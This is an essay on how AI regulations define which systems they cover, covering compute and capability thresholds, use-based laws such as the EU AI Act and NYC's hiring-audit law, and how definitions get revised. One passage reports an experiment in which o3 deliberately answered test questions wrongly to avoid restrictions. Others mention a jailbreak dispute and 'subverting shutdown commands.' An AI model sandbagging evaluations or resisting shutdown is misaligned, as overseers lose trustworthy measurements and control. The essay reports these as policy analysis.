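The administration has since announced another agreement, which applies to named companies. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls.

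### Two Anthropic models and an export rule

The government's strongest action against particular models came before the benchmark was due. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes as the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 had additional protections. If a question triggered them, the system passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, or did not answer it, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026).

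Three days later the Commerce Department used its power over exports to order Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals. As a result, the public lost access altogether. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the defence think tank RUSI, reports two grounds for the order. One was concern about "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, a category from American export law. The other was a disagreement over a suspected jailbreak (a way to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards), which an adversary might have exploited. Anthropic was able to restore both models on 1 July.

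The directive did not depend on any score. The benchmark was not due until the start of August, and the export category depends on officials' own judgment of whether a technology is essential to national security.

The jailbreak dispute also means that anyone writing a capability test has to decide whether to test the model with or without its safeguards. Biden's definition ignored safeguards, so it would have treated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike. Ignoring them is the cautious choice, but it gives developers no credit for protections that work, so a government that wants developers to build such protections may prefer to count them. If safeguards count, though, a model's legal status could change on the day somebody posts a new jailbreak online.

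At the government's request, OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, and the administration approved a wider launch in July. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called this an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models, in remarks PYMNTS quoted from Politico.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank that consistently opposes President Trump, concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. It says no single step created this system, but a company that has watched the government shut off a rival's models will not treat a request as optional. It concedes that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure and court review.

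Adam Conner, who wrote the article, returned to the subject in Lawfare in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns which models the framework covers, who has access to the text, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. His point about licensing is persuasive for the largest developers, although it rests on two companies' experience over a few weeks in June and July. Smaller companies may have the opposite problem, since Axios's sources expected many of those with less advanced systems to be left out.

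### Banning systems that match human ability

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, relies more heavily on a capability test than any other American proposal. It has not become law. Their summary defines a banned system as one that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone can easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. Individuals who break the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

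In November the libertarian magazine Reason charged that the ban would criminalise today's AI. The wording gives this charge a good deal of support. "Superintelligence" normally means abilities well beyond any human's, but this definition requires only that a system match human performance, and the summary does not specify whose. Today's models write software, translate, draft contracts and prove theorems, mostly better than the average adult and in some cases better than specialists. Leading models arguably already qualify if the comparison is with an average person, but probably not if it is with the best expert in each field, because the best lawyers and engineers still do things that models cannot.

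The word "easily" widens the ban further, because a model that falls short on its own may qualify once a programmer gives it a web browser, a memory and permission to work for several hours. Those additions are a week of ordinary work at a software company.

Supporters of the bill have a partial answer. American judges resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so a court would be unlikely to imprison someone for running a chatbot that thousands of businesses use. The bill would also pause advanced development until a new federal agency had working rules, and that agency could explain the terms. But a court that narrowed the definition to protect current developers might narrow it so much that the law could not stop future ones, and the pause would need its own definition of "advanced AI". In November Casar called a more limited ban, on AI that builds better AI,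 a priority for the next Congress. That ban would be easier to apply because it concerns something a developer does.

The clause on disempowering humanity has a different weakness, because it defines a system by the outcome that the law is meant to prevent. Some campaigners would go further and ban any system that could cause human extinction. That wording states their reason for wanting a ban, but it gives an inspector nothing to test. A company's lawyers could reply that nobody has shown that its next model would cause extinction, and nobody could prove them wrong before it happened. Those lawyers will look for a way around the statute, so it needs thresholds and warning signs that someone can check.

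Campaigners can reply that a statute can be more detailed than its slogan. People called the federal gun law of 1994 the assault weapons ban, but its text named particular models, listed features such as bayonet mounts, and limited magazines to ten rounds. The law also shows how a precise definition can go wrong. Several of the listed features had little to do with how many people a gun could kill. Manufacturers sold much the same rifles without those features, and many powerful hunting rifles were never covered.

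According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as "subverting shutdown commands" and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. These abilities are a better basis for a test. An engineer can order a model to shut down in an experiment and record what happens, but nobody can run that kind of experiment on the disempowerment of humanity.

### What a test result depends on

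Experiments like that also have problems, mostly because a capability score describes one model, under one set of conditions, on one day.

The oldest complaint about covering AI by capability concerns when to measure it. Developers can test partly trained copies of a model, but the last stages of training can add a lot of ability, so an early test may understate what the finished model can do. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 dealt with this by relying on what a developer could reasonably expect, which is a forecast rather than a measurement.

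*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses another way around the problem, which is to cover models because nobody yet understands them. A model would leave the category once regulators knew what it could do. American chemicals law does something similar. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that people have made in the United States, and a company needs permission to make anything not on it. The approach addresses the worry about unexpected capabilities, but chemicals have fixed formulas, whereas a developer may update a model every few weeks. Someone would have to decide whether each update counted as a new model.

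Scores also depend on how much compute the tester uses. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy, with a limited budget and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. The organisers had set 85% as the target for their main prize. A law with the same threshold would have covered the model only on the second result. Prompts, tools and the number of attempts can also change scores. A law could require testers to use the strongest setup available, but users keep finding better ones after a model's release.

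A company that wants a low score could therefore give the model one attempt at each task and no tools, then report the result truthfully. Legislators could attach duties to a company's own findings. Axios reports, for example, that OpenAI's Astra was the first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. But then a developer that tested carefully would take on duties that a careless one avoided.

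Models may also deliberately score below their real ability. In 2025 OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research gave o3 a chemistry test, along with documents suggesting that developers would not release a model that got more than half the answers right. In some runs o3 reasoned that it should get questions wrong on purpose, and did. The researchers could read the model's reasoning and had designed the situation to provoke this behavior, so the result does not show that models routinely do this. But any law with a capability threshold creates the same incentive, and a model could learn from text about the law that a high score brings restrictions.

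Benchmarks also become too easy quickly. Cybench is a public set of hacking puzzles taken from competitions. When Anthropic allowed ten attempts at each puzzle, Claude Sonnet 3.7, from February 2025, solved 35.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September, solved 76.5%. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was solving nearly all of them. A legal threshold of 50% on Cybench would have excluded Sonnet 3.7 and covered the two later models. That would be correct if 50% marked a dangerous level of skill, since the later models are better at hacking. But once every new model passes the test, officials can't use it to identify the few that need the closest attention unless they keep adding harder questions. Executive Order 14409 allows for this by telling agencies to "develop and maintain" their benchmark.

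Hacking puzzles are also a proxy for the harm a model could do. A model that solves them may still fail against a real company's network, where defenders are watching and nobody has planted a solution. A capability benchmark is a closer proxy for harm than training compute is, but its scores can still stop tracking harm, and developers can train models to do well on it.

All these problems are easier to manage when the government does the testing, but it then needs access to the models. To find out which models pass a test, officials must also examine some that fail. This may be why a senior NSA official wants access to "all" models, as DiMolfetta reported in August (*NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). Under a voluntary framework, the government gets only the models that companies choose to submit.

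The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) recommends using both compute thresholds and capability evaluations. In comments on a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, it called thresholds an excellent first filter and evaluations a promising complement. Under that arrangement, a developer knows before training that it will have to submit its model, and officials need to test dozens of models at most. Regulators would still need a power like the European Commission's to call in models below the threshold. To use it, they would need a reason to suspect a particular small model, and they might have to rely on outside researchers or a rival company to notice it first.

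## Can a law cover AI by what it is used for?

A law that covers AI by its use does not require anyone to measure a model. It can cover a language model when an employer uses it to rank applicants but not when the same model drafts a cover letter. Better training methods cannot make such a test obsolete. But often only the company knows exactly how it uses a system, and it has reasons to describe that use in a way that avoids coverage.

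### The EU's list of high-risk uses

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, policing, migration, and the courts and elections. The entries are fairly specific. Those under employment include filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, and deciding on promotions and dismissals. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records, and make sure people can oversee the systems. The Act also treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices.

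These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It moved the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The technical standards that companies need were late, and many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules were also behind schedule.

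The new dates also give developers a reason to sell early. A system that is on the market before its date stays outside the high-risk duties until its developer makes a significant change to the design, and the developer can keep selling it in the meantime. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without meeting the requirements. Most AI products change often, which limits the advantage, but the company would have a reason to argue that each change was minor. Developers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

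### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from the duties if it poses no significant risk because it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past human decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares for an assessment. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) gives the example of software that organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work.

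Developers make this assessment themselves, and preparing a decision is hard to distinguish from making it. Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications and has time to read 100. Software that sorts them "to help recruiters" determines which 1,900 go unread, even though a person makes every job offer. Software that scores applicants on their suitability stays covered because it is profiling them. It is less clear whether the law covers software that only moves CVs without a required licence to the bottom.

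The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would limit the exemption. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission wants it read narrowly, so that it does not cover part of a larger system if the system's combined outputs materially influence a decision about a person. A developer therefore could not qualify by dividing a hiring tool into several small "procedural" ones. A contract that forbids high-risk uses would also not count if the company's marketing contradicts it, according to Enzai, which sells AI compliance software. The guidelines will not bind courts, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the date for the final version.

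### New York City's hiring law

The best evidence on how companies respond to a use test comes from New York City. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must have it independently audited every year for differences by sex and race, must publish the results, and must notify applicants.

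The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection gave those words a narrow meaning. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement. Suppose two employers lease the same CV-scoring software. The first gives the score 40% of the weight and the interview and work history 30% each, so that employer needs an audit. The second gives the score 33%, the interview 33% and work history 34%, so it does not need one. Outsiders cannot see the weights either employer uses.

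In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers were complying, using a random sample of 391, mostly companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates or offered many internships. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes, as a keen job seeker might. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

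Researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

The 95% of employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer in this group might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have done the audit and kept the results private, which would be a violation. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell who had to publish an audit and so cannot tell whether a missing one is a violation. Eighteen audits would mean high compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools,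 but low compliance if 300 did.

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some were surely right, but nobody could check. One employer that accepted the law had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. Another in the sample had published an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool was not covered.

The published audits also look suspiciously good. Auditors compare how often different groups of applicants advance. If 20% of men and 15% of women get through, the ratio is 0.75, and American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Employers have a financial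 reason to hold back a bad result. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine under the city's law at $547,500 a year, but a bad audit could help applicants win a discrimination case worth much more.

The study is limited because it took place within five months of the law's start, and employers that recruit at Cornell mostly offer professional jobs. But its low counts match other early searches. *NYC AI Audit Law*, a September 2023 trade report by Fleischer-Black, found published results from only five companies.

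### The state audits the city

Outsiders could not tell whether employers were breaking the law, so enforcement depended heavily on the city's own checks. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of those checks. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* says the review covered the two years to June 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among 32 companies, where the city had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective".

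The 17 cases are only potential violations, but the gap between 17 and one means that the problem comes partly from weak checking, not only from the definition. The definition and weak checking also reinforce each other. 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a local blog that reposted the Comptroller's notice, says the city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI. The city relied on complaints, and applicants rarely complain about software they do not know about. The city has since promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

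New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021, before employers could ask a chatbot to rank a stack of CVs, yet its wording covers that practice without amendment. But a use test is much easier to evade than a technical one. Nvidia had to redesign a chip to get round the American export limits, and token sellers had to restructure their sales to remove one element of the Howey test. An employer can leave its software unchanged and rewrite the description of its hiring process, perhaps by adding a manager who approves the software's ranking each morning.

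Sometimes the manager does read the applications and often disagrees with the ranking. The software then matters less, and the law has done some good. Wright and colleagues accept that the definition may encourage employers to rely less on software. But a manager who approves everything in five minutes leaves the same paperwork as one who reads the applications.

### Colorado and California

Two American states have dealt with human reviewers in opposite ways.

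Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have covered "high-risk" systems that were a substantial factor in important decisions, and required reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms. It never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 while a lawsuit against it was pending (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May. The replacement drops the concept of "algorithmic discrimination" (Byte Back, 2026). It will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

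The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a decision about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or government services. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending people. Colorado's 2024 act required only that the output be capable of changing the outcome, so coverage is harder to prove under the new law. Companies must tell people that they use such technology and, within 30 days of turning someone down, explain its role. The person can then ask for a human to reconsider, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

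Colorado's law still covers a hiring tool with a human reviewer if the tool's ranking affects who gets the job. For the review to count as meaningful under the law, the reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the system, must consider the primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output".

The law also excludes a tool that someone uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review. But a language model that summarises CVs can determine an applicant's chances by what it leaves out, without producing a score. The law excludes spreadsheets too if they need human analysis and do not use machine learning, so an employer who ranks applicants by average test score in a spreadsheet would probably be outside the law.

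California's privacy agency finished its rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses must follow them from January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, jobs and health care. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially helped a person decide. The final version does not cover a tool if a human reviewer understands its output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A tool is still covered if the reviewer merely approves its output, but this makes the law's scope depend on what the reviewer understands and considers.

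The table shows how each law treats software that scores job applicants when a person makes the final choice.

| Law | What brings the software in | Effect of the human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluating or filtering applicants | Does not exempt software that profiles them |
| New York City Local Law 144 | The score outweighs every other factor, or overrules them | Takes the software out if another factor counts for at least as much and the score overrules nothing |
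| Colorado SB 26-189 | The score affects the outcome | None, while the score still affects the outcome |
| California rules | The software replaces human decision-making | Takes the software out if the review is genuine |

### Making a use harder to redescribe

Legislators' simplest response to this kind of evasion is to define the use by facts that the company cannot easily describe differently. Wright and colleagues would cover any system that produces a score or ranking from job seekers' data, whatever the employer says about how it uses the score. This definition would cover some employers who barely look at the scores, but an inspector could apply it by examining the software.

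The Digital Omnibus excludes AI that only assists users or improves efficiency from its definition of safety components, which gives manufacturers a reason to describe their products that way. However, a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its stated purpose.

Courts can also look past a nominal human decision-maker. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. This is the best evidence that a use test can still work when a company describes its system as doing something else, although it took a determined applicant and a case in the EU's highest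 court.

The EU also requires developers to register systems that they have judged to be exempt. The Commission proposed dropping this duty, but the law firm Freshfields (2026) reports that the proposal failed in negotiations. Developers must still name the condition they rely on, but the Digital Omnibus removed the requirement to publish a short summary of their reasons, which would have helped outsiders spot weak excuses. They must also write a full assessment before selling the system, and national authorities can ask for it. The register lists only developers who admit that their system falls within an Annex III area, so a company that insists its product has nothing to do with hiring does not have to register it.

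Another reply is to make the company prove that the law doesn't cover it. None of these laws does this, though Colorado's comes close. It requires companies to keep records for three years and lets the state's attorney general write rules that presume material influence in certain situations. A rule could presume that a score influenced the decision whenever the employer rejected nearly everyone who scored badly. The employer would then have to produce evidence of real review, which is easy if the review happened.

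There is hardly any evidence yet on whether registers or presumptions work, since the Colorado law starts in 2027 and the EU duties start at the end of that year. New York's experience suggests their success will depend on inspection. Colorado's legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law's first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra employee.

### Naming the output

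"Nudification" apps turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. The Digital Omnibus bans AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban does not mention any technique, compute threshold or type of app, so it also covers an app marketed as a swimwear fitting tool if the app produces such material.

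A developer breaks the rule by releasing a system intended for this purpose. It also does so by releasing a general image generator if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result, users can get them without significant technical changes, and the safeguards are inadequate. Safeguards count in the developer's favour, unlike under President Biden's definition of a dangerous model. Developers must also correct reported misuse, so a new way to evade the filters does not immediately make a product illegal if its developer responds. A user breaks the rule only by using a system for that purpose.

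The ban excludes cartoons and improvements to the contrast of an existing intimate picture. It covers only AI systems, so only other laws could apply to someone who makes the same image by hand in photo-editing software. It takes effect on 2 December 2026, so there is no evidence yet on how app makers will respond. But it should be harder to evade than a hiring law, because anyone can look at the picture, while outsiders can't see how a score influenced a hiring decision.

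### Dangers that come before any use

Defining AI by its use suits harms that happen when someone uses the system. Discrimination in hiring happens when an employer rejects an applicant, and a deepfake deceives when somebody believes it. The victim and the company are identifiable, and a regulator can examine the decision without knowing how the model works. Other laws also still apply. Colorado's law states that using automated technology is no defence to a discrimination claim, so an employer that avoids the new duties by describing its process differently can still lose a discrimination case.

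Maldonado would assign discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data to laws on how people use AI, and catastrophic risk to frontier laws.

That division makes sense because some dangers arise before a model has any use that a law could list. Someone could steal a half-trained model, or a model could sabotage its developer's systems before it has any customers. A developer also cannot take back an open model after publishing it, and someone who wants help with a chemical weapon will not file the assessment required of high-risk users.

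Use-based laws mostly exempt laboratories on purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act does not apply to systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research. Colorado's duties for developers do not apply to those who build tools only for research or for their own internal purposes. Even the nudification ban lets developers build models with the forbidden ability, and applies only when they release a system. These limits make sense for hiring software, which harms nobody until an employer uses it.

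The developer of a general-purpose model can also avoid some duties tied to listed uses. Under the AI Act, a company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one becomes responsible for it, and the original developer normally has to help with documents and technical access. The original developer is exempt from helping if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption is reasonable for hiring, where the new company can test the product on its own applicants. It would be a poor arrangement for a model that can design pathogens, because the company that trained the model is best placed to discover that ability.

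Legislators could try to close the gap by adding "training a model that could help someone make a biological weapon" to the list of uses. But a regulator would have to find out what the model can do, so this would be a capability test and would have the same measurement problems.

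## Who can move the line, and can developers know where it is?

How quickly a definition goes out of date depends on who can revise it as well as on its wording. Officials could change the 1991 American limit on supercomputer exports without a new statute, so they raised it repeatedly as computers improved. Only Congress could change the American definition of an automatic dialling system, also from 1991, and it left the wording alone for thirty years while the technology changed. But developers have more trouble knowing what a definition will cover next year when it is easy to change.

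A legislature can amend the statute, or let an agency adjust a numerical threshold or write the criteria. Courts can also reinterpret a broad phrase.

| Who makes the change | What they have to do | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Pass an amending law | About eight months for the EU's 2026 changes to the AI Act |
| Agency adjusting a number | In the EU, adopt the change and wait for objections | Three to six months after adoption |
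| Agency writing the criteria | In the US, publish a proposal, answer comments and issue a final rule | Several months to several years |
| Courts | Wait for a lawsuit and decide it, often with appeals | More than three years in the payphone case |

### Eight months in Brussels

Legislatures can take years to pass a law, but a deadline can speed them up. The European Parliament dates the AI Act's proposal to 2021 and its publication to July 2024. The Digital Omnibus moved faster because the duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it was in force by 27 July 2026.

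The European Union used the occasion to rewrite the Act's definition of "safety components", conceding in the preamble that developers could not tell from the old wording whether their systems counted. It also added the ban on nudification apps. The Commission could not have made either change alone, because its powers to amend the Act do not cover those articles.

Without a deadline, a legislature may take much longer to revisit a definition. Congress took eight years to overturn the Supreme Court's 1968 ruling on cable television.

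### A power the EU has not used

Article 51(3) of the AI Act allows the Commission to change the threshold of 10^25 FLOP without a new law. It does this through a delegated act, a binding rule it makes under a power granted by the legislature. The Commission must change the threshold "when necessary" to keep up with developments such as better training methods, and it can add benchmarks and other indicators.

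The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure. The Commission consults experts from each member state, adopts the act, and sends it to the Parliament and the Council. Either can block it within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time. The Commission's power to adopt these acts runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also revoke the power at any time.

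There is no sign that the Commission has used this power. The European Commission's *Article 51* shows the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, with the threshold still at 10^25. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises the November meeting of the AI Board, where national governments coordinate on the Act, and mentions no change to the threshold.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission would brief governments in September 2025 on its plans to update the threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, found that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The procedure does not explain the delay, because the longest objection period for a new figure adopted in September 2025 would have ended in March 2026, well before enforcement began in August.

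Part of the difficulty is deciding whether to raise or lower the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies, but that would also leave out more of the efficient models. The Commission decides when a change is "necessary", so it can postpone the argument indefinitely. A fixed review date would make that harder. The Act requires a yearly review of the list of high-risk uses but not of the compute threshold. A study for the Commission's own research centre by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed regular reviews of the threshold.

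### California's annual recommendation

California's legislature must adopt any change to the definitions in SB 53, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Early drafts let the state's Attorney General change them by regulation. Legislators removed that power and had the Department of Technology make yearly recommendations instead, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

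The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invited public comments until 1 June 2026. If the legislature acted on the report during 2027, the change would normally take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53 did. The compute needed for a given ability would have fallen a hundredfold by then, based on Ho's best guess about training methods.

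The department's instructions also make it much more likely to change the threshold than to bring in small models with dangerous abilities. It must keep "frontier model" applying to models "at the frontier" of AI development, which points towards raising the threshold as training runs grow. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria are sensible, but a capability test does badly on all of them, and a clause on distilled models would do only somewhat better.

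Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, had warned the state that legislators would probably not provide for updates unless somebody championed them. They identified three worries behind the resistance: companies dislike surprises, legislators fear that an agency will stretch the law, and agencies may lack expertise. They recommended regular reviews, proper funding, and a purpose clause that limits what an agency may do. For example, the clause could confine updates to the most advanced models in at least one field and to models that substantially increase a named risk. This seems a better compromise than SB 53's, because the agency could act without waiting for the legislature but could not extend a law on catastrophic risk to ordinary chatbots.

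### When an agency writes the criteria

The EU made its quickest change through guidance. The Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines in April 2025 (Mason Hayes & Curran, *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General-Purpose AI Model Guidelines*, 2025). The draft treated a model as general-purpose above 10^22 FLOP (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025), and the final version in July used 10^23. The Commission raised the threshold tenfold in about three months, and neither the Parliament nor the Council had a veto. It could do this easily because the guidelines do not bind the courts.

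A binding federal rule in the United States takes longer. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the usual "notice and comment" procedure, in which the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, responds to them, publishes a final rule, and normally waits another 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. A White House office also reviews the most economically important rules, which typically adds several months.

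An agency can skip some or all of these steps for "good cause". In October 2023, the Commerce Department waived the 30-day wait when it tightened its limits on chip exports to China. Congress can also shorten the procedure or set a deadline.

### Small motors and frontier models

A court can still strike down a finished rule, and rules are now harder to defend. For forty years, the *Chevron* doctrine required federal judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so an agency's reading now counts only as far as it persuades the judge.

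The Institute for Law & AI illustrates the effect with a dispute over electric motors. A federal energy law covers "small electric motors" but defines them loosely. In 2010 the Department of Energy interpreted the term to mean motors between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors above one horsepower were not small. The department won in 2011 because the court found the statute unclear and the department's reading reasonable. Today a judge would probably compare the two definitions and choose the better one, because the statute required the department to set efficiency standards for these motors but did not expressly direct it to define them.

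Suppose Congress regulated "frontier models", defined them only as the most advanced models, and told an agency to write safety standards for them. The agency announces that the term covers every model above 10^25 FLOP. A developer whose model used a tenth as much compute as the leading ones sues, arguing that its model is nowhere near the frontier. Before 2024, the agency needed only a reasonable explanation, such as that better methods had made such models dangerous. Now the judge would decide what "frontier" means, and the word's ordinary meaning helps the developer. Agencies know this and may choose cautious definitions to avoid lawsuits.

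*Loper Bright* changes much less where Congress has expressly told an agency to define a term. President Biden's executive order told the Commerce Department to define the covered models and update the definition regularly. A statute with the same wording would probably be safe on this point. In her dissent, Justice Elena Kagan listed the rules that will constrain AI among the questions that courts would now decide. The Institute thinks she probably overstated the effect, which seems right as long as Congress expressly tells the agency to define the term.

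A broadly worded law may not give an agency enough authority to change the definition later. Under the "major questions" doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in a 2022 case on power-plant emissions, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The Institute imagines a licensing law that lets an agency set the "technical conditions" for covered models. The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test after somebody invents a kind of AI that becomes highly capable with little compute. A sceptical court could hold that Congress never clearly approved licensing on that basis, which would block the change when it was most needed.

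The nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from handing over its lawmaking power, is a smaller threat. A statute satisfies it by giving the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has struck down laws under it only twice, both times in 1935. Justice Neil Gorsuch has argued for a stricter test that would let agencies fill in only the details, but the Court kept the existing test in 2025, in a case about telephone subsidies.

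Congress could avoid most of this trouble by naming the measures an agency may use. A clause that let the agency change the compute threshold, count inference, cover distilled models or add a capability test would leave judges little doubt about its authority. The clause would still fail if progress came from something it didn't list.

### Revision by judges

Courts can change what a broad phrase covers without anyone amending it, as they did when they decided that a fixed return on a payphone could count as profit. But they act only when somebody sues, and they may refuse, as the Supreme Court did with Facebook's text messages. Judges can also disagree, as two did over crypto tokens.

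Court rulings also tend to give developers less warning than new legislation or regulation. A new statute or regulation usually applies from a future date, while a court's reading normally applies to what the parties have already done, so a company may not learn that it had a duty until it loses a case about it.

### Why vague definitions are open to challenge

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a law to give people fair notice of what it forbids. A vague law fails to do this, and it also lets officials decide afterwards whom it covers. Courts apply the requirement most strictly to criminal laws. They tolerate more vagueness in business regulation, partly because companies can hire lawyers and ask the regulator what a rule means.

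Federal gun law lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that posed "a serious potential risk" of injury. The Supreme Court struck down that open-ended phrase in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), after four earlier cases had failed to settle what it meant. Biden's definition of a dangerous model had similar wording about tasks that pose "a serious risk" to security.

The comparison is not exact, because judges in the gun cases had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate its danger. The Court accepted that similar phrases are usually acceptable when they apply to what somebody actually did. A law based on how a particular model performed in a test would therefore be less open to challenge than one based on how dangerous such models generally are. The proposed ban on superintelligence is more open to challenge, because it threatens prison based on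 whether a system matches "human" performance without specifying which humans.

A federal agency that licensed AI models on unstated criteria would face the objection raised in *Hornsby v. Allen* (1964). Atlanta had refused a woman a liquor licence without giving a reason, and a federal appeals court held that a city must have standards that applicants can find out. Courts demand especially clear standards for permits to speak, and developers could argue that publishing a model is speech. Some judges have accepted that argument for source code, but a model's parameters are a harder case because people can't read them.

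An agency that moves the line must also give notice. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside the Federal Communications Commission's rulings against two television networks because the agency had tightened its indecency policy after the programmes aired. A regulator that lowered a compute threshold could not safely use the new figure to punish developers for what they did before the change.

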